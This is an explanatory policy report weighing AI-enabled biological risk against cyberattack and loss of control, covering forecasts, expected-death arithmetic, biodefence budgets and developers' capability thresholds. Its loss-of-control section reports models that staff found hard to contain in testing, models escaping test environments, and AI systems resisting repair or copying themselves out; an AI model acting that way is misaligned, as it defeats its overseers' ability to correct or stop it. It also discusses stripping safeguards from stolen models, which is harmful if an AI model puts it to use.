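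Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how a more worrying trial result would change the risk of a large outbreak. If 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without it, the median forecast would be 0.7% a year, up from 0.3% if only 5% of the AI group succeeded. A fivefold increase in the laboratory success rate would therefore roughly double the forecast risk, since the other barriers would remain. Most forecasters did not expect such a result soon, predicting that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in 2030. Forecasters have underestimated AI's progress on biology tests before, so these predictions may also be too low.

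Published figures differ partly because they use different definitions. In October 2025, the crowd forecast in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was a 7% chance that human bioengineering would cause a high-consequence biological event before 2030. That is nearly 2% a year, several times the institute's median. But the question also covered outbreaks among animals and plants, which could be very costly without killing anyone.

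### What the formula gives

The institute did not ask about a world without AI, so the 0.3% has to serve as the baseline. If the probability with AI is 1.5% and the loss is the survey's minimum of 100,000 deaths, AI adds 1.2 percentage points of risk, or 1,200 expected deaths a year.

An epidemic that passed the minimum death toll might kill far more people. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths for an attack that grows into an epidemic. The table shows how the answer changes if that figure replaces the minimum, or if the 0.7% forecast replaces the 1.5% forecast.

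| Assumptions | Probability without and with AI | Deaths in an epidemic | Added deaths expected per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey medians and minimum loss | 0.3% and 1.5% | 100,000 | 1,200 |
| A deadlier epidemic | 0.3% and 1.5% | 2.5 million | 30,000 |
| A smaller effect of AI | 0.3% and 0.7% | 100,000 | 400 |

One change multiplies the result by 25 and the other divides it by three. All three results are imprecise and could be too low or too high. The 0.3% already includes some help from AI, so subtracting it removes too much. But experts who imagine more capable AI are probably also imagining more advanced biotechnology, which would add to the danger independently of AI.

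The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected safeguards to make a large difference too. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, which on the minimum loss means 950 added deaths a year. The estimate fell to 0.4%, or 100 added deaths, if developers also kept the leading models closed and protected them against attempts to get round their safeguards, and the law required synthesis screening. This is encouraging for policy, but it is a forecast, and the experts had no record of real attacks to base it on.

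Righetti, who also worked on the 2025 survey, made a more detailed calculation for one danger, an epidemic started by an individual or a very small group. He multiplies six quantities: the number of people with suitable education and money, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share who could overcome the practical and legal obstacles, the share who would try, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths. He then supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to do the laboratory work and also helps with planning. Without further safeguards, the yearly probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower figures, with a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and from 2,000 deaths to 8,000. (These totals come from simulations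 over a range of values, so the central figures don't multiply out exactly.)

The uncertainty in Righetti's estimates is larger than the effect he is trying to measure. His 90% range for the yearly probability is 0.02% to 1.4% without the extra help from AI, and 0.15% to 13% with it. The top of the range without that help is higher than his central estimate with it. He rates the evidence as low for laboratory success, for the share of people who would try, and for the chance that a release would become an epidemic. Because his model multiplies these values, a tenfold error in any of them makes a tenfold error in the result. For example, he assumes that fewer than one in a million capable people would try in a given year, and public data are barely enough to tell that rate from one in ten million. His estimate also doesn't independently confirm the institute's survey, because he used answers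 from the same experts and superforecasters to set some of his values.

### The record of past attacks

Terrorists have rarely used biological agents and have killed few people with them. In one of the two best-known cases of recent decades, the Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo tried several times in the 1990s to produce or use anthrax and botulinum toxin. None of these attempts is known to have killed anyone, and the group turned to the nerve gas sarin, a chemical weapon, which it released in the Tokyo subway in 1995. In the other case, someone sent letters containing anthrax through the US mail in 2001. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological threats (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), reports that the letters killed five people, infected 17 others and led to billions of dollars in clean-up costs.

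States have a worse record with biological weapons than non-state attackers. During the Second World War, Japan's Unit 731 deliberately infected prisoners with plague, cholera and anthrax, and the Soviet Union later prepared smallpox as a weapon on an industrial scale. In 1979, an accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory at Sverdlovsk killed at least 64 people, more than ten times as many as the 2001 anthrax letters.

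This history is good evidence that biological attacks are hard to carry out and that few people attempt them, and it suggests why. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that the people and governments most capable of biological attack have mostly not wanted to carry one out, and that most of those who wanted to could not. States feared that they would be condemned and that a disease would spread back to their own people.

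A short record is much less informative about catastrophes. Suppose no biological attack has killed more than 100,000 people in the past 50 years. If the true risk had been 0.3% a year throughout, the chance of 50 years without such an attack would have been 86%. At 1.5% a year, the chance would still have been 47%, and even at almost 6% it would have been about one in 20. Fifty years without such an attack therefore cannot show which of the institute's two medians is nearer the truth.

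Even the number of epidemics that people have caused by accident is uncertain. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus behind COVID-19 came from animals or from a research-related incident. If it came from a research-related incident, there has been at least one such epidemic in 50 years, and a baseline of 0.3% looks low. If it came from animals, COVID-19 was a natural outbreak and doesn't affect that baseline.

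Past death tolls are also a poor guide to expected deaths. A record of five deaths in several decades is consistent with an estimate of 2,000 a year, because nearly all of the 2,000 come from a rare event that has not yet happened. The record also comes from a time when attackers had no AI to advise them. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think current systems could plausibly have supplied knowledge that Aum Shinrikyo lacked. That may be right, but nobody can test it, and the novices in the 2025 trial mostly failed even with expert-level models.

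### Comparison with cyberattack

Cyberattack is the clearest example of a dangerous ability AI already has. SecureBio describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in the software behind power grids, financial networks and hospitals. Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access so they could fix their systems before others had the model.

A model can do much of a cyberattack itself by finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and running that code. A biological attack still needs a person to obtain materials and make the experiments work. This difference also makes cyber risk easier to test. Testers can have a model attack a copy of real software and see whether it breaks in, which is close to measuring the harmful act. Nobody can ethically run the equivalent test in biology.

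Current evidence on biology is more worrying than it was in 2025, but it remains indirect. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the models did not reach its higher threshold, which covers novel weapons, but found this much less clear than for earlier models. The company rated the remaining catastrophic risk from novel weapons as low, though higher than for any previous model. These are a developer's judgements about its own products, and they concern what the models could help people do rather than what anyone has done with them.

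Cyberattack is the more likely risk and has better evidence behind it. Biological risk is potentially more severe, because cyberattacks mostly cost money and disrupt services, although an attack on a hospital or power grid can kill. Engineers can also restore many systems from backups and repair the flaw, whereas deaths are permanent.

These differences do not guarantee that biology has the larger added risk. Righetti treats 12,000 deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion. At that rate, the 1,200 deaths a year in the first row of the table are equivalent to about $10 billion, and AI would match them by adding that much to the world's yearly losses from cyberattacks. If an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, AI would have to add about $250 billion a year. Frequent moderate losses can equal a rare catastrophe in the formula, and anyone who still ranks the catastrophe higher is giving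 weight to its irreversibility.

The incentives for attack and defence also differ. Cybercrime makes money through ransoms and theft, so AI gives a large criminal industry a better tool. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out that biological weapons have no comparable business model and appeal mostly to people with ideological or strategic aims. That makes attacks less likely. But companies are the victims of cyberattacks and pay to protect themselves, whereas the harm from an epidemic falls mainly on the public. An AI or biotechnology company that neglects biosecurity would bear only a small part of that harm. Governments therefore have a reason to give biology more attention than the probability of an attack alone would justify, because the market will provide less defence against it.

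### Comparison with loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who can't correct or stop them. In the worst case, this could be as deadly as any epidemic and harder to reverse, because the systems might resist attempts to repair the damage. No such catastrophe has happened, so its probability is even harder to estimate than that of a biological attack.

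More troubling evidence emerged in November 2026, when *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, reported that more than two dozen sources saw a dangerous and widening gap between AI's power and people's control over it. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) gives a fuller account of the Axios story. The sources described unreleased models that were increasingly difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain or control even during internal testing. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies, offer narrower products to a limited group, or stop training more powerful ones.

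The Axios sources are anonymous, their alarm doesn't measure the risk, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a journalist. Still, the sources are familiar with the companies' internal debates and with the models they describe, which outsiders can't inspect, and there are too many of them to dismiss as a few unhappy employees. They also reported trouble that had already occurred in testing, whereas a year or two earlier much of the argument about loss of control was about what future systems might do. But a model that escapes a test environment is still far from causing a catastrophe, just as a good answer to a virology question is far from causing an epidemic.

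Biological risk and loss of control partly overlap. Developers rely on their models to refuse dangerous biology requests, and on their servers to keep those models contained. If a company cannot control a model, it cannot count on either protection. An AI system with harmful goals might also use biology to pursue them, and a ranking that counted a resulting epidemic under both risks would count the same deaths twice. This overlap favours work on control, because better control would also reduce some of the biological risk, though not the risk from someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards.

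### Surveys that rank the risks side by side

The institute's biosecurity surveys covered only biology, so they cannot show whether respondents would worry more about other risks. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports on an earlier forecasting tournament, held by the institute in 2022, that did compare risks. Its 169 participants judged biology less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's later surveys used a much lower threshold, an epidemic with 100,000 deaths. Biology might well rank higher among events that kill hundreds of thousands of people than among events that threaten civilisation. The forecasters also made their predictions before most of the AI progress that now worries biosecurity experts.

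*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a survey of hundreds of AI models. At their default settings, 88% of their answers named loss of control as the main cause of existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term future. Their average estimate of the total risk was 10.2%. The agreement among the models is weak evidence because their answers are not independent. They learned from overlapping collections of human writing, and much of what people have written about existential risk from AI concerns loss of control. The same study found no such agreement among human experts.

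### The case for putting biology first

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is the most prominent person to single out biology. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) sets out five risks to civilisation, including AI systems that develop goals of their own, misuse by individuals and small groups, and misuse by powerful states. Amodei calls biology "by far the area I'm most worried about", because it could do so much damage and is so hard to defend against. He is comparing it with cyberattacks, chemical weapons and nuclear technology, and he discusses AI's own goals as a separate risk. His view therefore supports putting biology first among the kinds of misuse, but not ahead of loss of control.

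SecureBio shares his worry about the scale of destruction, as do Sherwood-Randall and colleagues. A contagious agent copies itself, so the harm from a single release does not depend on how much material the attacker could make, whereas each explosion needs another bomb. This argument applies only to contagious agents. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, which is one reason the 2001 letters killed five people and did not start an epidemic.

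SecureBio also describes biological risks as "offense-dominant", meaning that attack is easier than defence. Once an unfamiliar disease is spreading, health officials have to notice and identify it, and companies have to develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. By contrast, a software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, although many owners will be slow to install it. Defenders are at less of a disadvantage before the release of a pathogen. The experts in the institute's survey thought that safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders would together remove most of the extra risk. On balance, this strengthens the case for biosecurity, since a danger that people can reduce deserves more effort.

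Another argument is that a biological attack needs very few people. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues attribute the 2001 anthrax letters to one insider with laboratory access. Righetti estimates that the world has about 20 million science graduates with enough money to attempt such a project, compared with about 150,000 people with doctorates in wet-lab biology. A small rise in the graduates' ability could therefore add more capable people than a large rise in the specialists' ability. If the world has been safe because the people with the skill lacked the motive, an AI system that gives that skill to millions of others weakens this protection.

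Righetti himself gives the best reply to this argument, which is that most people who begin a long and difficult project give it up. He estimates that of those willing to spend one month on a biological attack, about a third would continue for three months and only 8% for a year, partly because there are easier ways to cause harm. Help that only improved the chances of the most persistent few would add little to the risk. To raise it a great deal, AI would have to make the work quick and reliable enough for people who would otherwise stop.

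The case for biology also has a precautionary version, which does not depend on proof of uplift. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), notes by a University of Virginia researcher on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, records that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all released models with stronger biological safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Waiting for proof would make little sense if the proof might be an epidemic. But being unable to rule out a danger is a low bar, and after the reports of November 2026 the argument applies at least as well to loss of control. The argument therefore justifies safeguards in biology but does not show that biology should come first.

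### The case against

Sceptics' first objection concerns the evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025), a paper from a leading conference on the social effects of computing, links the attention to biology to a burst of media coverage that often featured heads of companies and think tanks. It calls for more precise and rigorous studies of biological risk. On this view, biology rose to the top of the agenda because influential people described frightening possibilities before researchers had measured the risk.

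Part of that criticism is now out of date, because the paper first appeared in 2024, before the main uplift trials. Their results support the sceptics on laboratory work but count against them on computer-based tasks. The objection to the role of company leaders still has some force, because Amodei's company sells the technology he warns about, and saying that its models might be dangerous also implies that they are powerful. But the same is true of AI companies' warnings about cyberattack and loss of control, so the objection is no reason to give biology in particular a lower priority.

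The sceptics' second argument is that biological work has to be done physically. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* for the winter of 2025–26 found that laboratory robots were not widespread and that even advanced laboratories usually needed a person to help them. Until that changes, the physical work also gives police and suppliers a chance to notice an attacker. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues accept that the need for hands-on skill is still a significant barrier but expect automation and AI troubleshooting to reduce it. They are probably right that the barrier will shrink, but how fast it shrinks matters more for policy, and nobody has measured that.

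Others accept that the biological danger is real but think other harms are larger or more likely. The alarmed employees in the Axios report worry most about models their companies cannot control. Anyone who runs a hospital's computers has good reason to worry most about cyberattacks, which do not require a series of difficult physical steps. The best argument for putting biology first is that current harm is a poor measure of future harm when the harm comes in rare, very large events. A policy based only on the most recent damage would never prepare for an unprecedented catastrophe. But loss of control would also be unprecedented, so this argument supports putting biology ahead of cyberattacks, not ahead of loss of control.

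In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a reason to doubt the value of singling out one danger. They consider AI a transformative technology but expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit how quickly its abilities affect society. They favour a broad portfolio of defences and think the most neglected part is resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt any strategy that depends mainly on keeping those models from people who would misuse them.

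Kapoor and colleagues were writing about AI in general, so applying their argument to biology is an inference. It supports investing in public-health defence and makes the ranking of risks matter less, because a government can fund that defence without first deciding how much AI adds to the biological risk. But a government that funds many defences still has to divide a limited budget among them, and they are not interchangeable. A stock of vaccines, for example, does not help when a cyberattack shuts down a power grid.

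## What would giving biosecurity priority mean in practice?

Giving biosecurity priority can mean always putting it ahead of other concerns, giving it the largest share of money and staff, or requiring biological safeguards before a company releases a model. The first is hard to defend. The other two can be reasonable, but whether either is wise depends as much on what the available measures cost and prevent as on how biological risks rank against others.

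### Three meanings of priority

If biosecurity always came first, a government would pay for every useful biosecurity measure before it spent anything on preventing cyberattacks or loss of control over AI. Philosophers call this lexical priority, because a dictionary lists every word beginning with A before any word beginning with B. The rule would absurdly put a programme that cut the risk of an epidemic by a millionth ahead of one that halved the world's losses from cyberattacks.

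Giving biosecurity priority can mean giving it the largest share of funding, as Britain recently did. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 package that includes £165 million for biosecurity, £130 million for two cyber-defence projects and £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which studies the abilities and risks of new AI systems. Biosecurity gets about 40% of that £415 million, and the other work is funded at the same time. None of these projects stops a company from releasing a model.

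A condition on release costs the government little, because developers bear most of the expense. Some have imposed one on themselves, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. But in *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (July 2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel of former officials and legislators, found no federal framework that required developers even to evaluate biological risk before a public release. Evaluation protects people only if someone can act on a bad result. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists the authority to stop a deployment among the things the United States lacks.

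A person can consistently accept one kind of priority and reject another. Someone who expects capable models to be widely available regardless of the law, as Kapoor and colleagues do, might put most of the money into vaccines and see little point in delaying releases. Someone else might spend most of the budget on cyber defence, where the damage is already visible, and still insist on biological safeguards before release, because an epidemic can't be undone. Even lexical priority doesn't guarantee biosecurity the largest share of the budget. If all the useful biosecurity measures cost $50 million and the budget is $500 million, biosecurity is funded first but receives only a tenth of the total.

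A release condition also doesn't require anyone to rank the risks. A regulator could require adequate safeguards against biological threats, hacking and loss of control, and delay the release of any model that lacked them for even one of these risks. Ranking would then matter only for deciding how to divide testers' time.

### Why the largest risk need not get the next dollar

Budgets do force a choice, and a simple rule helps with it:

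value of a measure = expected harm averted ÷ cost

The expected harm averted is the harm a risk would cause in an average year, multiplied by the share of it that the measure would remove. The cost should include delays to useful research as well as money. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Measure | Expected deaths a year without it | Share averted | Deaths averted | Yearly cost | Deaths averted per $1 million |
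|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the larger risk | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | $100 million | 1 |
| Aimed at the smaller risk | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | $20 million | 10 |
| Useful against both | 10,000 and 2,000 | 1% and 5% | 200 | $50 million | 4 |

The smaller risk should get the first $20 million, although it kills a fifth as many people as the larger one, because the measure against it is cheap and works fairly well. But the easiest improvements usually come first, and if a second $20 million would save only ten more people, that money would do more good elsewhere. Under this rule, the ranking of measures therefore changes as the money is spent.

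The size of each risk still affects which measure is better. If the larger risk were ten times as bad as the table assumes, the measure against it would save 1,000 people, as many as the measure against the smaller risk. Estimates of the risks from AI may well be wrong by that much, so comparisons between biology and loss of control are unreliable. Two biosecurity measures against the same danger are easier to compare, because the size of the danger multiplies the value of each equally. The choice then depends only on how much of the danger each measure removes and what it costs. People who disagree by a factor of 100 about the probability of an attack can still agree that one safeguard is better value than another.

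Few people have tried to rank measures in this way. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) comes close, since it considers both how practical measures are and how much they would achieve. Its list ranges from rewards for people who report flaws in safeguards to better enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment. However, feasibility is not the same as cost, so a measure that is easy to adopt can still be poor value.

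### Measures that serve several risks

Model security, or protecting a model's parameters from theft, is the clearest example of a shared measure. A thief who copies a hosted model can run it without its developer's monitoring and try to remove its safeguards, whether the aim is to attack a hospital's computers or to get help with a pathogen. Some of these protections would also make it harder for an AI system to copy itself out of the company.

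Incident reporting is similar. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the law to require it for high-risk AI systems, along with tests before release and monitoring for misuse afterwards. One reporting office could handle a failed biology safeguard, a theft and a model that escaped its test environment. It would also see patterns that no single company can, such as one person trying the same request on several companies' models.

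Work on outside evaluation for biosecurity would only partly carry over to other AI risks. SecureBio points out that outside testers' access varies between developers, that companies often decide what the testers may examine, and that nobody has to act on the findings. Rules that fixed these problems could help people who test for hacking or loss of control as much as those who test for biology. But the tests themselves don't transfer. A virology exam doesn't measure a model's hacking ability, and a laboratory trial with novices is useful only for biology.

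Other measures work only against biological threats. They include DNA screening, disease surveillance, vaccines and the Belfer Center's proposed federal licensing of sensitive laboratory equipment. Their narrower scope is no reason to reject them, because a cheap measure such as DNA screening may be better value than a shared measure that costs far more.

Shared measures reduce more than one risk, so an agency responsible for only one will undervalue them. In the table, the shared measure averts four deaths per $1 million, but an agency that considered only its own risk would count two. Shared measures also hedge against mistakes in the ranking. If the larger risk turned out to be ten times as bad, the shared measure would avert 22 deaths per $1 million and become the best of the three. Their weakness is that one failure can remove protection against every risk they cover, as when a stolen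 model has lost its safeguards against all kinds of misuse.

### Does attention to one risk crowd out another?

A worried government can increase its total spending, so money for one risk need not come out of another's budget. Skilled people and legislative time are harder to increase. Few people can evaluate a model's knowledge of virology, and a congressional committee writing one AI law is probably not working on another at the same time.

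There is little evidence so far that spending on biology has deprived other AI safety work of funding. Cyber defence and the AI Security Institute also received money from the same British package, although nobody can know what they would have received without the spending on biology.

The United States offers a better test of the reverse worry, because cyber risk came to dominate its AI agenda in the spring of 2026. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April, the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair called an urgent meeting, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready* (Bailey, 2026) recounts that in May the White House floated a system for vetting the most advanced models before release, then abandoned it within 48 hours. Lawfare reports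 that a June executive order began a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the order's aim as oversight of cybersecurity risks.

But the White House cut its biosecurity staff well before Mythos, so cyber risk can't explain the cuts. About 30 people worked on biosecurity there at the end of the Biden administration, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. Former officials told the Washington Post, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the team shrank rapidly after President Trump returned to office, and that at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity.

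Interest in the subject grew over the same period. A workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research (2026), at a US nuclear weapons laboratory, describes AI and biology as having moved from a "boutique issue" to "center stage" in two years. A danger can evidently attract much discussion while the government loses the people who deal with it, so staff and budgets are better measures of priority than speeches and conferences.

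Biology received more government attention after the cyber scare. The newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reports that the June order and letters in favour of DNA screening came in the same week. The Jerusalem Post reports that by August OpenAI had briefed the White House and several agencies on biological risks, and a new initiative was bringing together the White House cybersecurity office and a senior health official. Alarm about hacking may have made officials more willing to act on other dangers, though the timing doesn't prove that. A review process designed around hacking could still leave biology out.

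### Pandemic defence as a rival use of the money

Instead of restricting AI, a government could spend the money on limiting the damage from any outbreak, whether natural, accidental or deliberate.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that natural and accidental outbreaks kill an average of 20,000 people a year, and that better preparation would prevent 5% of deaths from any outbreak. If AI-assisted attacks would add 1,000 deaths a year, preparation would save 1,050 people a year. If they would add 10,000, it would save 1,500. People whose estimates of AI-assisted deaths differ tenfold would therefore differ by less than half on the value of preparation, but tenfold on the value of a safeguard that stops only AI-assisted attacks. This is a strong argument for preparation, but most of the benefit has nothing to do with AI. Much of the money should therefore come from health budgets, and it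 would be odd to count the full cost as spending on AI safety.

Disease surveillance works by gaining time. If cases double every five days, an alarm that comes 15 days earlier lets the response begin with an eighth as many cases. Sherwood-Randall told Goldsmith, in *Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall on Bioweapons in the Age of AI*, that a nationwide early-warning system is the critical missing piece in the United States, and that the current system tests only for pathogens already on a list. Her Harvard report recommends testing wastewater across the country with metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect unfamiliar pathogens. Such broad testing will also pick up many harmless oddities, a serious practical concern after the false alarms from BioWatch, so it needs laboratories that can check alarms quickly. Graham (2026), in *DHS exploring new biosurveillance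 capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*, reports that the US Department of Homeland Security is rethinking how it detects biological agents.

Protective equipment has a different advantage, because a good mask can work before anyone has identified the disease. Vaccines target specific pathogens and take longer to develop. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues therefore want prototype vaccines ready for the families of viruses most likely to cause a serious epidemic. They would also require major hospitals to keep staff and contracts for clinical trials in place, so that doctors could start testing a treatment without first negotiating who pays.

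These measures are hard to sustain between emergencies. The Trump administration closed the White House pandemic office and reopened it in the spring of 2026, after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In September, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) still called for the White House to rebuild its capacity. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a trust fund for early warning, with multiyear funding that increases automatically in an emergency. The fund would help with surveillance but wouldn't prevent a president from closing the pandemic office again.

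### Deterrence by resilience

The Harvard report also claims that preparation can prevent attacks as well as limit them. Governments have traditionally deterred attackers by threatening to punish them or by making an attack hard to carry out. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think these approaches are no longer enough, because AI and cheaper biotechnology give more people the means to attack. Under what they call "deterrence by resilience", a country would detect an outbreak early, work out who caused it and recover quickly. An attacker who expected this would have less to gain.

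Sherwood-Randall told Goldsmith that the parts produce this effect only in combination, so she would prefer one comprehensive law, though she accepts that Congress may have to pass it in pieces. On her view, scoring each measure separately misses their combined effect. She is partly right, because a threat to retaliate isn't credible if nobody can identify the attacker, and a vaccine factory can't respond to an outbreak nobody has noticed. But masks and hospital trials save lives even if they deter no one, so a government that can't afford the whole programme still has good reason to fund parts of it.

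The deterrence argument is strongest for states, which have something to lose and usually want a military or political advantage. Sherwood-Randall herself says that individuals and small groups are harder to deter. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible may accept killing fewer, and deterrence doesn't prevent accidents. Her account of the threat also goes beyond the evidence. She says that work that once took a doctorate and a secret government laboratory now takes a laptop and an AI account, but most novices in the 2025 trial failed at harmless tasks in a fully equipped laboratory.

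If deterrence fails, prevention and preparation are partly substitutes. Suppose attacks would kill 1,000 people in an average year. Safeguards that stopped half the attacks would save 500, and so would preparation that halved the deaths from each attack. Together they would save 750 rather than 1,000, because preparation would save lives only in the attacks that still happened. Preparation therefore saves fewer people from attacks when a government already has good safeguards, but it saves just as many from natural outbreaks.

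Preparation also has limits that money won't easily remove. Biology currently favours the attacker, according to a 2025 RAND report that *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises, but a defender who is behind may still gain a lot from the next improvement. Monitoring reduces privacy, and Goldsmith worries that a programme like Sherwood-Randall's would give the federal government much more power to watch laboratories and individuals.

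### What AI can add to defence

Edward You, who worked on biosecurity policy at the FBI, argues in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that AI's uses in biodefence deserve at least as much attention as its dangers. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its biodefence programme, says AI could detect unusual patterns of illness across human, animal and plant records that different agencies now hold separately. AI could also identify possible vaccines and drugs, and help investigators judge whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or intentional.

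Some of this work has begun. In its 2026 report on its biological security strategy, the UK government credits a University of Cambridge team with the first vaccine designed entirely by AI, meant to protect against whole families of viruses. Such a vaccine could be ready before anyone knew which virus would spread. But designing a vaccine is only an early step towards one that doctors can use.

AI helps most with tasks done at a computer, so it favours people who already have laboratories and trained staff, and most of those people are trying to cure diseases. But defenders have to show that a vaccine is safe, while an attacker has no such duty. If trials and factories are the bottleneck, funding faster trials may help defenders more than funding a better design model.

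### What governments are paying for

Britain's largest recent commitments are to buildings and conventional laboratories. Defra's *Greater security delivered for the British people with record billion-pound investment* (2025) announced £1 billion for a National Biosecurity Centre. The defence ministry plans to spend £580 million over four years on infrastructure at its science laboratory, including a new biodefence facility, according to Lab Design News' *Engineering the Vanguard*.

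The £165 million in the October 2026 package is small by comparison. Of this, £65 million is for surveillance and for medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against priority pathogens. The other £100 million is for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes as an independent non-profit. The lab will begin with early detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments, so Britain's main new investment in AI and biosecurity is defensive. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) notes that the government named no director, site or start date, and didn't say how many years the £100 million has to last.

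OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the lab up to £200 million more in computing, credits for their models and technical support. Credits can't pay for a clinical trial or a technician, so the headline total of £300 million overstates what the lab can spend. The companies will also give the lab's scientists trusted access to their models. That could be worth more than the credits, because researchers who study dangerous diseases have to ask questions that public models often refuse to answer.

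## Who should have access to AI models with advanced biology skills?

The best arrangement so far gives everyone a capable hosted model with its riskiest biology skills blocked, and gives fuller access to researchers who can show who they are and what they are working on. Anthropic and OpenAI now work roughly this way. But the blocking also stops a lot of harmless science, and checking someone's identity doesn't reveal their intentions. The arrangement also lets private companies decide which laboratories may use the most capable tools.

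### From test results to a release

A developer releasing a model tests it, compares the results with a capability threshold, chooses safeguards, decides which users get which abilities, and then monitors how people use them.

Developers run many of the biology tests with the safeguards off, to learn what someone could do after stealing the model or getting past its filters. The results are benchmark scores, written plans and reports from experts who worked with the model. The thresholds are written descriptions of abilities, so someone has to judge whether the results show that the model has the ability described.

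Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) has two similar thresholds, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) has one. The table paraphrases all five.

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
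|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon | CB-2: the model could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons |
| OpenAI | High: the model could meaningfully help people with basic relevant training create a known biological or chemical threat | Critical: the model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process itself with laboratory equipment |
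| Google DeepMind | Uplift level 1: the model could help people with low or medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | None |

Anthropic and OpenAI both separate known weapons from new ones, but they measure help slightly differently. OpenAI compares a model with the tools people had in 2021, so a new model can't look harmless just because models OpenAI has released since then already give the same help. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, so the company has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how many victims there would be. Published estimates of both are very uncertain.

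Each company has said what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI will not release a High model without stronger security and safeguards it considers sufficient, and it requires safeguards for a Critical model during development too. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body must accept the argument that the safeguards are adequate before general release. Anthropic applied a package of protections called ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, although it was unsure whether the model had reached the threshold, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk*. ASL-3 combines filters against weapons-related requests with stronger protection against theft of the model.

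To limit misuse of a hosted model, developers can manage access, monitor use, train the model to decline dangerous requests, and run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers.

### How Anthropic judged its latest models

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1. That month it also treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, but decided "with some uncertainty" that it fell short of CB-2. In November it concluded that Mythos 5.2, its most capable public model, was still below CB-2.

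Part of the evidence on Mythos 5.2 came from an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to work on a scientific problem with the model. One scenario concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria, and the other rare earths. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), his review of the system card. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 said they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario. Graders estimated that the reports made with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for reports made with Opus 5.5.

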